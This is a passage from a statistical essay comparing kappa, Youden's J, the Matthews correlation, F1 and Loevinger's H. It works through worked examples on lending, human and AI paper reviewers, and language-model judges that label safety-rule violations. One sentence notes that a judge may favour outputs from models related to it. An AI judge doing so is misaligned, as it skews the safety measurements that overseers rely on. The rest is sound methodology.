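| Kappa, calculated | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| H, calculated | 1 | 1 |

The published averages imply that the critical version accepted only about two papers and the permissive version rejected only about six, and that the conference made the same decision on all of them. Neither version was useful in practice for sorting papers. Their accuracies differ by almost seven percentage points because the conference rejected slightly more than half of the papers, so rejecting nearly everything gives a higher accuracy than accepting nearly everything. Kappa removes that difference and is close to 0 for both. H is 1 for both, but only because of those few acceptances and rejections.

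Ebert and Milne also object to holding the number of forecasts fixed. A forecaster can issue as many warnings as the weather calls for, so they see no reason to compare forecasters only with others who issued the same number. They write that forecasting is "not a handicap sport". This argument is persuasive for tornadoes, but much less so for a bank with money for 100 loans or a conference with room for 300 papers, where the number of acceptances is part of the task. In those cases, nobody could have done better than the best performance possible at that number.

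Kappa is best defended as only a measure of how much a classifier reduces errors relative to chance, a reading that Ebert and Milne accept. This reading does not assume that any lender could avoid all errors, just as a doctor can say that a treatment cut deaths by 30% without claiming that anyone could cut them to zero.

But defending kappa this way means giving up much of the original claim. The lender that accepts 200 people makes 140 errors, compared with 320 expected by chance, and the lender that accepts 400 makes 260, compared with 440. Each makes 180 fewer errors than chance. The reductions are 56% and 41% because the numbers of errors expected by chance differ, and 200 of the 440 are unavoidable when 400 people are accepted. Both percentages are correct, but they don't show that the first lender has better scores, and here the two lenders' scores are identical.

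Warrens offers a different defence for studies of two raters. If one rater says yes more often than the other, they disagree, so a measure of agreement shouldn't reach 1. He therefore thinks H is the wrong choice for raters, though a good one for test questions. The same reasoning supports kappa for a classifier that is supposed to reproduce the true labels, but not when someone else has set the acceptance rate.

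### Žliobaitė's nine classifiers

Žliobaitė tested kappa on nine classifiers for the Adult data. She trained logistic regression, naive Bayes and a decision tree in three ways each: with gender as an input, without it, and without it but with some training labels switched. The base rate was 24.7%. The table lists her results in order of accuracy, with a last column calculated from her figures.

| | Acceptance rate | Accuracy | Kappa | H |
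|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with gender | 19.6% | 0.851 | 0.569 | 0.67 |
| Tree, without gender | 19.6% | 0.850 | 0.567 | 0.66 |
| Logistic, with gender | 20.2% | 0.849 | 0.567 | 0.65 |
| Logistic, without gender | 20.1% | 0.849 | 0.566 | 0.65 |
| Tree, labels switched | 22.9% | 0.835 | 0.546 | 0.57 |
| Logistic, labels switched | 22.1% | 0.835 | 0.539 | 0.58 |
| Naive Bayes, with gender | 15.4% | 0.819 | 0.442 | 0.62 |
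| Naive Bayes, labels switched | 15.4% | 0.815 | 0.433 | 0.60 |
| Naive Bayes, without gender | 14.4% | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.62 |

Kappa ranks the classifiers in the same order as accuracy and also separates two pairs that tie on accuracy. The tree and the logistic regression with switched labels both have an accuracy of 0.835, but the tree accepts slightly more people and has the higher kappa, 0.546 against 0.539. The other two logistic regressions, which also tie on accuracy, differ in kappa by only 0.001.

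Kappa also widens the gaps between the classifiers. The best and worst are 3.7 percentage points apart in accuracy and 15.2 points apart in kappa. Most of the increase is a change of scale, because dividing by 1 − R (about a third here) roughly triples every difference. If the worst classifier had kept its accuracy but accepted 19.6% of people, as the best one did, its kappa would have been about 0.463, which is 10.6 points below the best one's. The other 4.6 points come from its lower acceptance rate.

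H ranks all three naive Bayes classifiers above the tree and the logistic regression with switched labels, although naive Bayes has the lowest accuracy and the lowest kappa. Naive Bayes accepted fewer people, and a slightly larger share of them had high incomes (about 71% for naive Bayes with gender, against 69% for logistic regression with switched labels). A stricter threshold would probably have raised that share for the other methods too, so naive Bayes may score higher on H because of its low acceptance rate.

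Her correction for discrimination mattered more than her correction for accuracy. For the three classifiers that used gender, men's and women's acceptance rates differed by 0.183, 0.135 and 0.179. All three differences are below the 0.199 in the true labels, so the classifiers seem to discriminate less than the data. Dividing each difference by its largest possible value gives the classifiers scores of 0.614, 0.597 and 0.619, all above the 0.544 for the data, so after the correction they seem to discriminate more.

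These nine classifiers therefore don't show accuracy choosing the wrong one, perhaps because their acceptance rates, between 14% and 23%, are too close together. Acceptance rates vary much more in Goethals and colleagues' results on a version of the same data. The classifier that accepted 0.5% of people was more accurate than the method that accepted 39.3%, but their kappas are about 0.03 and 0.39. Kappa is right to reverse the order, because the scores behind the second method were much better at ranking people.

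### When the acceptance rates are equal

Žliobaitė ended her paper by remarking that accuracy is good enough if the acceptance rate is fixed, both in the data and in the classifiers' output. In the notation used here, p and q are both fixed. The proof is short. Random accuracy, R = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), depends only on p and q, so it is the same for every classifier in the comparison. Then

κ = (A − R)/(1 − R) = A/(1 − R) − R/(1 − R)

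is a straight line in A with a positive slope, leaving aside the undefined case R = 1. The classifier with the higher accuracy must have the higher kappa. H is also a straight line in A with a positive slope, for any q strictly between 0 and 1, because the highest possible accuracy also depends only on p and q.

For lenders that accept 200 of the 1,000 applicants, κ = (A − 0.68)/0.32, where A is accuracy. Replacing one unqualified person among the 200 with a qualified one corrects two decisions, which raises accuracy by 0.002 and kappa by about 0.006. All these measures rank such lenders in the same order as a simple count of the qualified people each accepted.

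The acceptance rate and the base rate both have to be equal. If two lenders each accept 20% of applicants but serve populations with different base rates, their chance agreement R differs, so accuracy and kappa can rank them differently.

### AI and human decisions about papers

Recent studies of AI reviewers compare decision-makers that accept very different shares of papers. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested an automated reviewer on past ICLR submissions and used an experiment at another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS 2021, as the human benchmark. The NeurIPS organizers sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees and compared the decisions (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

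Excluding withdrawn papers, both committees accepted 99 papers and both rejected 462. The first committee accepted 107 that the second rejected, and the second accepted 96 that the first rejected. The table treats the first committee's decisions as the true labels. The AI reviewer's kappa and H are approximate because they are calculated from rounded error rates.

| | Human committee | AI reviewer |
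|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 27% | 35% |
| Acceptance rate | 26% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| H | 0.33 | 0.59 |

The human committee has higher accuracy than the AI reviewer, their kappas are about equal, and the AI reviewer has a much higher H. Kappa gives the most sensible comparison of the three, but it isn't conclusive. The papers came from different conferences with different base rates. If the AI reviewer kept its true and false positive rates at a base rate of 27%, its kappa would be about 0.29, slightly below the committee's. Its accuracy also has a margin of error of ±0.10. On papers from 2025, which it can't have seen in training, its kappa is about 0.29.

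The NeurIPS experiment also shows kappa changing when a mismatch between the two rates can't be the cause. The two committees' rates were nearly equal throughout, so kappa could have come close to 1. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated how far the committees' disagreements fell below the level expected from random decisions, which is almost the same calculation as kappa. They counted withdrawn papers as agreements. The reduction was 35% at both the actual acceptance rate of 22.7% and a more generous 34.4%. It fell to 25% at 16.0% and to only 8% at 3.1%, where a paper counted as accepted only if a committee had chosen it for a talk or a spotlight. At 3.1%, the committees accepted 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three. They agreed less about which papers were outstanding than about which were acceptable, perhaps partly because committees also choose talks for their broad interest.

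In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) compared AI and human decisions more cleanly. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, the human reviews of 230 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and asked it to accept or reject each paper. Human organizers had made the real decisions from the same reviews.

| | AI accepted | AI rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference accepted | 44 | 63 | 107 |
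| Conference rejected | 0 | 123 | 123 |
| Total | 44 | 186 | 230 |

The AI agreed with the conference on 167 papers, so its accuracy is 0.726. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have an accuracy of 0.521, so the AI's kappa is 0.43. The conference accepted all 44 papers that the AI accepted. A reviewer that accepts 44 papers when the conference accepts 107 can't have a higher kappa than this, so H is 1.

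Sharma and colleagues also split the papers into two groups, those where the human organizers' summaries of the reviews showed little sign of AI help and those where they showed more. The AI's decisions have a kappa of 0.47 in the first group and 0.39 in the second. H is 1 in both groups, so the difference in kappa comes entirely from the acceptance rates. The conference accepted 41% of papers in the first group and 52% in the second, while the AI accepted 18% and 20%.

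The AI may have ranked papers much as the organizers did and set a stricter threshold, or it may have recognized only the clearest acceptances. The counts fit both explanations because they don't show how the AI would have ranked the 186 papers it rejected. If it had accepted 63 more papers, for a total of 107, its kappa would have been 1 if it chose them perfectly and about 0.27 if it chose them at random.

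## Kappa compared with balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation

The AI reviewer that accepted 44 of 230 papers had a kappa of 0.43. The same decisions had a Matthews correlation of 0.52, an F1 of 0.58 and a balanced accuracy of 0.71. Researchers use all three as alternatives to kappa, and the choice of measure can change which of two classifiers scores higher.

- *Youden's J*, as before, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of qualified applicants accepted and the share of unqualified applicants rejected. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as J.
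- The *Matthews correlation*, also called phi, is the ordinary correlation between the decisions and the true labels, with "accepted" and "qualified" coded as 1 and their opposites as 0.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and *precision*, the share of accepted applicants who are qualified. It ignores correct rejections.

The five-band lender's scores are the same in every row below, and only the threshold moves.

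| Acceptance rate | Accuracy | Kappa | J | Matthews correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.33 |

All of them change with the acceptance rate, so none measures the quality of the ranking alone.

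### One numerator, three denominators

Kappa, J and the Matthews correlation are more closely related than their definitions suggest. As before, p is the base rate, q the acceptance rate and t the share of all applicants who are both accepted and qualified. The earlier formula t − pq = p(1 − p) × (true positive rate − false positive rate) gives

J = (t − pq)/[p(1 − p)].

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. For variables coded 0 and 1, the covariance is t − pq and the standard deviations are √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Since A − R, the accuracy above chance, equals 2(t − pq), all three measures have the same numerator:

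- κ = (A − R)/(1 − R)
- J = (A − R)/[2p(1 − p)]
- Matthews correlation = (A − R)/[2√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))]

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, derive the shared numerator from properties that a measure should have. One is a constant baseline, which means that random classifiers get the same average score at every acceptance rate. Kappa, J and the Matthews correlation have this property, while accuracy and F1 don't. Another is symmetry, which means that swapping the decisions and the true labels leaves the score unchanged. They prove, under mild smoothness conditions, that any two-class measure with all but one of their properties must be t − pq multiplied by a factor that depends only on p(1 − p) and q(1 − q).

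They had to leave out the property of behaving like a distance, which means that two classifiers that are both close to the truth must also be close to each other. Accuracy has this property, but no measure can have it together with a constant baseline and still improve with every corrected error.

J's denominator doesn't contain q, so it is the same for all classifiers that assess the same applicants (0.32 in the example). Ranking them by J therefore gives the same order as ranking them by A − R. The lenders that accept 200 and 400 people both beat chance by 0.18, so both have a J of 0.56, although their kappas differ.

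The acceptance rate still limits J, even though q isn't in the denominator. A perfect ranking has a J of 0.50 if the lender accepts 100 people, 1 if it accepts 200 and 0.75 if it accepts 400. A lender with perfect scores and money for only 100 loans therefore has a lower J than the five-band lender that makes 200. The lender with perfect scores has a higher kappa and Matthews correlation, at 0.62 and 0.67 against 0.56 for both measures. But if it made only 50 loans, its Matthews correlation would be only 0.46.

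### Kappa and the Matthews correlation

Kappa is never further from zero than the Matthews correlation. To see why, write x = p(1 − q) and y = q(1 − p). Kappa's denominator is x + y, and that of the Matthews correlation is 2√(xy). Because (√x − √y)² can't be negative,

x + y ≥ 2√(xy).

The numerators are the same, so kappa is the smaller of the two measures in absolute value. They are equal only if x = y, which means p = q, or if both are 0. In the table above, they are equal at an acceptance rate of 0.2 and diverge at lower and higher rates.

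Delgado and Tibau express the same relationship with averages of two quantities from the formulas for Loevinger's H: precision corrected for chance, (precision − p)/(1 − p), and the true positive rate corrected for chance, (true positive rate − q)/(1 − q).

When a classifier does better than chance, kappa is the harmonic mean of these two numbers and the Matthews correlation is their geometric mean. For the lender that accepts 100 people, the two numbers are 0.75 and 0.33, so kappa is 0.46 and the Matthews correlation is 0.50. The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller number than the geometric mean is, so very high precision offsets a low true positive rate less in kappa than in the Matthews correlation.

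This matters most for very cautious classifiers. The lender that accepts a single qualified applicant has a Matthews correlation of 0.063 but a kappa of 0.008. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) traces this to the denominator of the Matthews correlation, which shrinks as decisions become more one-sided, and this raises the score.

Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends the Matthews correlation because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion table. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) also recommends it over J. *The Problem with Kappa* (Powers, 2012) recommends J for judging how well a classifier predicts and the Matthews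 correlation for comparing two equally valid sets of ratings.

### F1 becomes kappa after a correction for chance

F1 looks like the odd one out because it has no baseline at all. In the notation used here, F1 = 2t/(p + q). A random classifier has t = pq on average, so its F1 is 2pq/(p + q). Subtracting this and rescaling so that a perfect score is still 1 gives

(F1 − random F1)/(1 − random F1) = (2t − 2pq)/(p + q − 2pq) = κ,

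because p + q − 2pq equals 1 − R. The lender that accepts 200 people has an F1 of 0.65, and a random classifier would have 0.20. The corrected score is 0.45/0.80 = 0.56, the same as kappa.

Warrens credits this result to Fleiss in 1975 and Zegers in 1986, and gives a general reason for it. Once p and q are fixed, F1 is a straight line in accuracy:

F1 = 1 − (1 − A)/(p + q).

This correction turns any score into kappa if the score is a linear function of accuracy and equals 1 when accuracy equals 1. J is also a linear function of accuracy, but its line passes through 1 at an accuracy of 1 only if p = q or p = 1/2. Otherwise, J remains a different measure from kappa.

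When fewer than half of applicants are qualified, random accuracy falls as the lender accepts more people. F1 is not corrected for chance either, and random F1 rises with the acceptance rate whatever share of applicants is qualified. It goes from 0 to 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.33 in the example. A lender can therefore score better on accuracy by rejecting nearly everyone, and better on F1 by accepting nearly everyone. Suppose a lender accepts 50 people from band 1, of whom 40 are qualified. Its F1 is 0.32, slightly below the 0.33 from accepting all 1,000 applicants. Its kappa is 0.26, against 0 for accepting everyone.

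F1 also depends on which outcome counts as positive. If rejection is the positive outcome, the lender that accepts 200 people has an F1 of 0.91 instead of 0.65. A random classifier would then have an F1 of 0.80, so the chance-corrected F1 is still 0.56.

### Where each measure sets the threshold

The number of applicants a lender must accept to get the highest score also differs between measures. Suppose the lender considers one more applicant, who is qualified with probability s. On average, accepting this applicant raises accuracy if s is above one half, J if s is above the base rate p, and F1 if s is above half the current F1. The threshold for J is p because accepting the applicant changes t − pq by (s − p)/n on average.

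Kappa's cutoff lies between those for accuracy and J. Accepting the applicant adds 2(s − p)/n to the numerator and (1 − 2p)/n to the denominator. The fraction rises if the first is more than κ times the second, which means

s > (1 − κ) × p + κ × ½.

A lender can raise its kappa by accepting any applicant whose chance of being qualified is above a cutoff, which is close to the base rate when kappa is near 0 and close to one half when kappa is near 1.

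For the lender that has accepted the top two bands, the cutoffs are 0.50 for accuracy, 0.37 for kappa and the Matthews correlation, 0.33 for F1 and 0.20 for J. Exactly 20% of the applicants in band 3 are qualified, so adding that band leaves J unchanged and lowers the other four measures.

Gösgens and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using a model from the weather service of Yandex, a Russian technology company. The model estimates the probability of rain or snow at a given place over the next two hours. They applied six thresholds to the same probabilities to produce six sets of yes-or-no forecasts. They then checked over 12 days how often two measures disagreed about which of two thresholds was better.

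| Measures compared | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and balanced accuracy | 96.5% |
| Kappa and balanced accuracy | 58.9% |
| Kappa and accuracy | 37.5% |
| Kappa and Matthews correlation | 6.7% |
| Kappa and F1 | 3.3% |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy gave opposite results almost every time. We would expect this from the cutoffs if most of the thresholds lay between the base rate of rain and one half, because raising the threshold within that range improves accuracy but lowers balanced accuracy.

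The close match between kappa and F1 has a simple explanation too. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, show that, at a fixed base rate, accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and kappa each rank classifiers in the same order as some weighted accuracy. Each kind of decision gets a weight, and the score is the weight of the correct decisions divided by the weight of all decisions. At a base rate of 20%, with the weight of a wrong acceptance set to 1, their formulas give these weights:

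| | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Wrong rejection | Wrong acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kappa | 1.88 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Kappa's weights are almost the same as F1's, and the difference shrinks as the base rate falls. Balanced accuracy differs from the others because it weights the two kinds of error unequally. It counts rejecting a qualified applicant as four times as bad as accepting an unqualified one, only because unqualified applicants are four times as common.

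### Choosing a model to label other models' outputs

Companies that develop language models often want to know what share of a model's outputs break a safety rule. People can't read them all, so another language model, called a *judge*, labels them. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, recommend using balanced accuracy to choose the judge. Their argument begins with the judge's purpose.

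Suppose a share x of a model's outputs break the rule. The judge flags a share

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x),

where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. If a second model's share of violations is higher by Δx, the judge flags a larger share of its outputs, and the difference is

Δy = (TPR − FPR) × Δx = J × Δx.

A judge with a J of 0.5 therefore shrinks a real difference of ten percentage points to five. Collot and colleagues conclude that a judge with a higher J is better for comparing models. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model, which they acknowledge may not hold, for example when a judge favours outputs from models related to it.

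They tested the idea in 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had five models, with 1% to 50% of their outputs breaking the rule, and three judges, with true and false positive rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then used each measure to select a judge, based on a separate set of labelled examples.

| Measure used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
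|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Average of the two classes' F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Choosing at random would succeed about a third of the time. The simulation supports balanced accuracy over accuracy and F1, but it didn't include kappa or the Matthews correlation. It also drew judges so widely that about half were worse than guessing, which is unlikely among judges that a company would seriously consider. (The main text says the simulation used 200 outputs per model and 800 labelled examples, while the appendix says 2,000 of each.)

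### Two pairs of judges

Collot and colleagues also give two real cases, each with two judges and 1,000 labelled outputs. In the first, 83 outputs break a safety rule. Judge A finds 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B finds 47 and raises 69. The second case concerns response format, and 200 outputs are positive. Judge A finds 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while judge B finds 40 and raises none. The table adds kappa and the Matthews correlation, calculated from these counts, with denominators in brackets.

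| | Case 1, judge A | Case 1, judge B | Case 2, judge A | Case 2, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 19.6% | 11.6% | 7% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.830 | 0.840 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy above chance | 0.093 | 0.075 | 0.072 | 0.064 |
| J | 0.61 (0.152) | 0.49 (0.152) | 0.23 (0.320) | 0.20 (0.320) |
| Kappa | 0.38 (0.246) | 0.42 (0.180) | 0.30 (0.242) | 0.29 (0.224) |
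| Matthews correlation | 0.427 (0.219) | 0.423 (0.177) | 0.35 (0.204) | 0.41 (0.157) |

In both cases, Judge A beats chance by more and J's denominator is the same for both judges, so A has the higher J.

In case 1, A's improvement over chance is 25% larger than B's. But A flags many more outputs, which makes its kappa denominator 37% larger, so B has the higher kappa. A's denominator for the Matthews correlation is 24% larger, so A and B have almost the same Matthews correlation.

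In case 2, A's improvement is 12.5% larger than B's. A's kappa denominator is only 8% larger, so A has a slightly higher kappa. A's denominator for the Matthews correlation is 30% larger, so B scores well above A on that measure.

The cases differ in that both judges in case 1 flag more outputs than are positive, while both in case 2 flag fewer. When positives are the minority, flagging more outputs raises kappa's denominator by a larger proportion than the Matthews correlation's if the judge already flags too many, and by a smaller proportion if it flags too few. Kappa therefore penalizes extra flagging more than the Matthews correlation does in case 1, and less in case 2.

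Collot and colleagues say that balanced accuracy "correctly identifies" A as the better judge in both cases. In case 1, A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms. J is higher for A because, at this base rate, one missed violation lowers J as much as about 11 false alarms do. A team that spends an hour investigating every flagged output might reasonably choose B.

Their own goal of comparing models doesn't clearly favour A either, because Δy = J × Δx leaves out sampling error. If a team knows a judge's J, it can undo the shrinkage by dividing by J, but it can't remove the random variation that comes from labelling a limited number of outputs. Suppose the team labels n outputs from each of two models whose violation rates are close to the base rate p. The standard error of the difference between the two flagged shares is about √(2q(1 − q)/n). Dividing the expected difference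 by this error gives

J × Δx / √(2q(1 − q)/n) = (Matthews correlation) × Δx / √(2p(1 − p)/n).

The last part, Δx / √(2p(1 − p)/n), is the ratio that a perfect judge would achieve. An imperfect judge achieves only m times that ratio, where m is its Matthews correlation, so the team needs 1/m² times as many outputs as with a perfect judge to detect the same difference. In case 2, the team needs about 8 times as many with judge A and 6 times as many with judge B, so B is better for detecting the difference, although its J is lower. In case 1, the team needs about 5.5 times as many with either judge, so the two are about equally good.

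When labelled outputs are scarce, the Matthews correlation is a better guide than J to how well a judge can tell two models apart, at least if the models' violation rates are similar to the rate in the labelled examples. J still describes how much a judge shrinks the differences between models, and with very large samples the noise hardly matters.

### Chance correction when the truth is known

Collot and colleagues reject kappa partly because, in their view, it measures consistency between two raters, whereas a judge should match the truth. They write, "Correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known."

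J contradicts this. A judge that flags a random share q of outputs flags, on average, the same share of violations as of harmless outputs, so its J averages 0 and its balanced accuracy averages ½ for every q. Correcting balanced accuracy for chance gives (balanced accuracy − ½)/(1 − ½), which is J. Balanced accuracy needs no further correction because its random baseline is the same for every judge. Accuracy has no such fixed baseline, which helps explain why it did worse in their simulation.

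Powers goes further and counts J as a member of the kappa family. He writes it as

J = (true positive rate − q)/(1 − p),

where q is the true positive rate that a random classifier would achieve. Knowing the truth doesn't make this subtraction unnecessary. A judge that flags 90% of all outputs at random will find about 90% of violations, even if every label in the test set is correct.

Their objection is stronger against kappa's denominator. Lowering the score when one rater says yes more often than the other makes sense if the two raters should agree. But a company that only wants to know which of two models breaks the rules more often may not care if the judge flags too many outputs, as long as it does so equally for both models.

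In many applications, the "true" label is itself a person's opinion. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses kappa to test whether a language model grades answers as people do. It first checks how well the model's scores correlate with human scores, then compares the model's average kappa with the human annotators to their average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. A model counts as human-like if its average is within one standard deviation of that figure. The objection doesn't apply here because the aim is to measure agreement between raters.

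### Can a worse classifier have a higher kappa?

Delgado and Tibau raise a more serious objection, that a worse classifier can have a higher kappa even with the same true labels. They therefore recommend the Matthews correlation instead. One of their examples has one correct acceptance, one wrong acceptance, one correct rejection and a growing number of wrong rejections.

| Wrong rejections | Base rate | Accuracy | Kappa | Matthews correlation |
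|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 71% | 0.29 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| 20 | 91% | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.45 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.49 |

The Matthews correlation falls steadily towards −0.5. Kappa falls at first, then climbs back towards 0 as the errors pile up, which looks absurd.

But the true labels change in this example, because each extra wrong rejection adds a qualified applicant to the test set, and the base rate climbs from 50% to 98%. Gösgens and colleagues proved that with two categories and a fixed set of applicants, correcting any single error raises kappa, as long as the classifier doesn't put everyone in one category. So under those conditions, a classifier that makes all of another's mistakes and some more can't have the higher kappa.

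The anomaly also requires a classifier that is worse than chance. Kappa is 2(ad − bc) divided by a sum of products of the row and column totals, where b and c count the two kinds of error. Adding an error of either kind can't raise ad − bc and always increases the denominator, so a positive kappa must fall, but a negative kappa can rise because the larger denominator brings it closer to 0. Every kappa is also negative in both of Delgado and Tibau's numerical tables for three categories.

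They also found a case where kappa and the Matthews correlation, m, always rank classifiers in the same order. If a classifier makes only one kind of error, kappa equals 2m²/(1 + m²). For positive m, kappa then rises whenever m does, and the two never differ by more than about 0.13. The AI reviewer with a kappa of 0.43 and a Matthews correlation of 0.52 is an example, since it never accepted a paper that the conference rejected.

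The example is no reason to avoid kappa when comparing two-category classifiers that beat chance and assess the same applicants. The warning matters more when there are three or more categories, because correcting an error can then lower kappa. But Gösgens and colleagues show that it can also lower the Matthews correlation, so switching to that measure doesn't solve the problem.

### What the gap between kappa and phi shows

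Rao and Callison-Burch suggest using the two measures together. They audited 24 recent papers that use language models as judges or evaluators and found that the choice of measure was hard to separate from other decisions, such as how to treat ties, invalid answers and refusals. The papers seldom explained those decisions. Several papers with graded scores reported two or three correlation coefficients.

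For yes-or-no verdicts, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, phi and the Matthews correlation are all equal, provided that both values occur in each set of labels, so reporting more than one of them adds no information. Spearman's coefficient, for example, is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. Replacing two values with two ranks only shifts or stretches the scale, which doesn't change the correlation.

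Kappa does add something, according to Rao and Callison-Burch, because the gap between kappa and phi shows how far the judge's rate of positive verdicts has drifted from the human rate. The formulas bear this out for the ratio of the two measures. If r is the odds of a positive label, p/(1 − p), divided by the odds of a positive verdict, q/(1 − q), then

κ/phi = 2√r/(1 + r).

The ratio depends only on the two acceptance rates. It is 1 when they match and falls as they move apart. The AI reviewer accepted 19% of papers and the conference accepted 47%, which gives a ratio of 0.82.

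The gap between kappa and phi is a weak diagnostic, though. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, people say yes to 50 cases out of 100 and the judge says yes to 60. Kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408, a difference that rounding would hide in most papers. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, both measures are 0 however different the rates are. The gap also can't distinguish a judge that is too strict from one that is too lenient, because r and 1/r give the same ratio.

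Rao and Callison-Burch recognize this last problem and recommend publishing the confusion table, or at least precision and the true positive rate. With the table, a reader can subtract p from q. In their example the difference is ten percentage points, and its positive sign means that the judge gives too many yes verdicts.

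## When to use kappa and when to use something else

Which measure to use depends on what the comparison is for. Kappa is a good choice when four conditions hold:

- The classifiers assess the same applicants, or samples from the same population.
- Each classifier chose its own acceptance rate.
- The two kinds of error cost about the same.
- The labels are themselves human judgments, so a classifier that accepts a different share of applicants is disagreeing with the people who made the labels.

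A conference choosing between several AI reviewers would meet all four conditions if it tested them on the same past papers, let each accept as many as it liked, and considered both kinds of mistake equally bad. The last of the four is the least strict. Kappa still corrects for chance when the labels are facts, such as whether a borrower repaid, but there is less reason to lower a classifier's score for an acceptance rate that differs from the base rate.

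### When a condition fails

If a lender has money for exactly 200 loans, it should set each classifier's threshold so that the classifier accepts 200 applicants. It can then compare accuracy or precision. At equal acceptance rates, both rank the classifiers in the same order as kappa, and precision is easier to explain. The five-band lender's precision is 65% with 200 loans and 42.5% with 400. Setting the thresholds requires each classifier's scores, because a list of yes-or-no decisions doesn't show whom the classifier would have accepted next.

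Comparing whole ROC curves shows which classifier ranks people better overall. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, Martin Bland's teaching material at the University of York, compares the curves for two blood tests that help to identify heart attacks. The areas under the curves are 0.975 and 0.983, so the second test may be slightly better at ranking patients. But the area averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so a classifier with a smaller area can still be better at the threshold a lender needs.

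Youden's J is safer than kappa for comparing classifiers tested on populations with different base rates. Unlike kappa, it doesn't change with the base rate, as long as the true and false positive rates stay the same across populations.

### Putting a cost on each error

A lender that knows what its errors cost can add up the costs. Suppose a wrong acceptance costs one unit and a wrong rejection costs four. If the five-band lender accepts 100 people, it makes 20 wrong acceptances and 120 wrong rejections, which cost 20 + 4 × 120 = 500 units. The table shows the total for three cost ratios, in the same units.

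| Cost of a wrong rejection | 100 accepted | 200 accepted | 400 accepted | 600 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 | 260 | 420 |
| 4 | 500 | 350 | 350 | 450 |
| 10 | 1,220 | 770 | 530 | 510 |

When a wrong rejection is four times as bad as a wrong acceptance, accepting 200 people is as good as accepting 400, because band 3 contains one qualified person for every four unqualified ones. Kappa is still higher for accepting 200 (0.56) than for accepting 400 (0.41).

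The lender doesn't need to know the ratio exactly. Accepting 200 people is cheapest for any ratio between 1 and 4, accepting 400 is cheapest between 4 and 9, and accepting 600 is cheapest between 9 and 39.

J gives the same order as total cost at one particular ratio. Let c be the cost of a wrong rejection. The average cost per applicant is

c(p − t) + (q − t) = cp(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If c = (1 − p)/p, this becomes

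(1 − p)(1 − TPR + FPR) = (1 − p)(1 − J).

Minimizing the cost is then the same as maximizing J. In the example, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the total cost for 1,000 applicants is 800(1 − J), which gives the 500, 350, 350 and 450 in the table. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio would be 99. Anyone who ranks classifiers on the same applicants by J or balanced accuracy accepts the ratio set by the base rate, so it is worth checking whether that ratio is reasonable.

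Kappa implies a cost ratio too. As shown earlier, the lender that accepts 200 people can raise its kappa by accepting anyone whose chance of being qualified is above 0.37. A lender minimizing costs would use the same cutoff if a wrong rejection cost about 1.7 times as much as a wrong acceptance (0.63/0.37).

### Kraemer's indices and weighted kappa

Classifiers that make different kinds of errors can have similar kappas. The University of York material gives two invented tests for a disease that affects 5 people out of 100. One test finds four of the five and raises five false alarms, while the other finds two and raises none. Their kappas are almost the same, at 0.54 and 0.56, but the first test is better if missing a case is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

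In 1992 the biostatistician Helena Kraemer proposed correcting two success rates for chance separately. One is the true positive rate. The other is *specificity*, the share of unqualified applicants whom the classifier rejects. As Mackinnon (2000), in *A spreadsheet for the calculation of comprehensive statistics*, explains, chance alone would produce a true positive rate of q and a specificity of 1 − q. Subtracting these chance levels and rescaling gives

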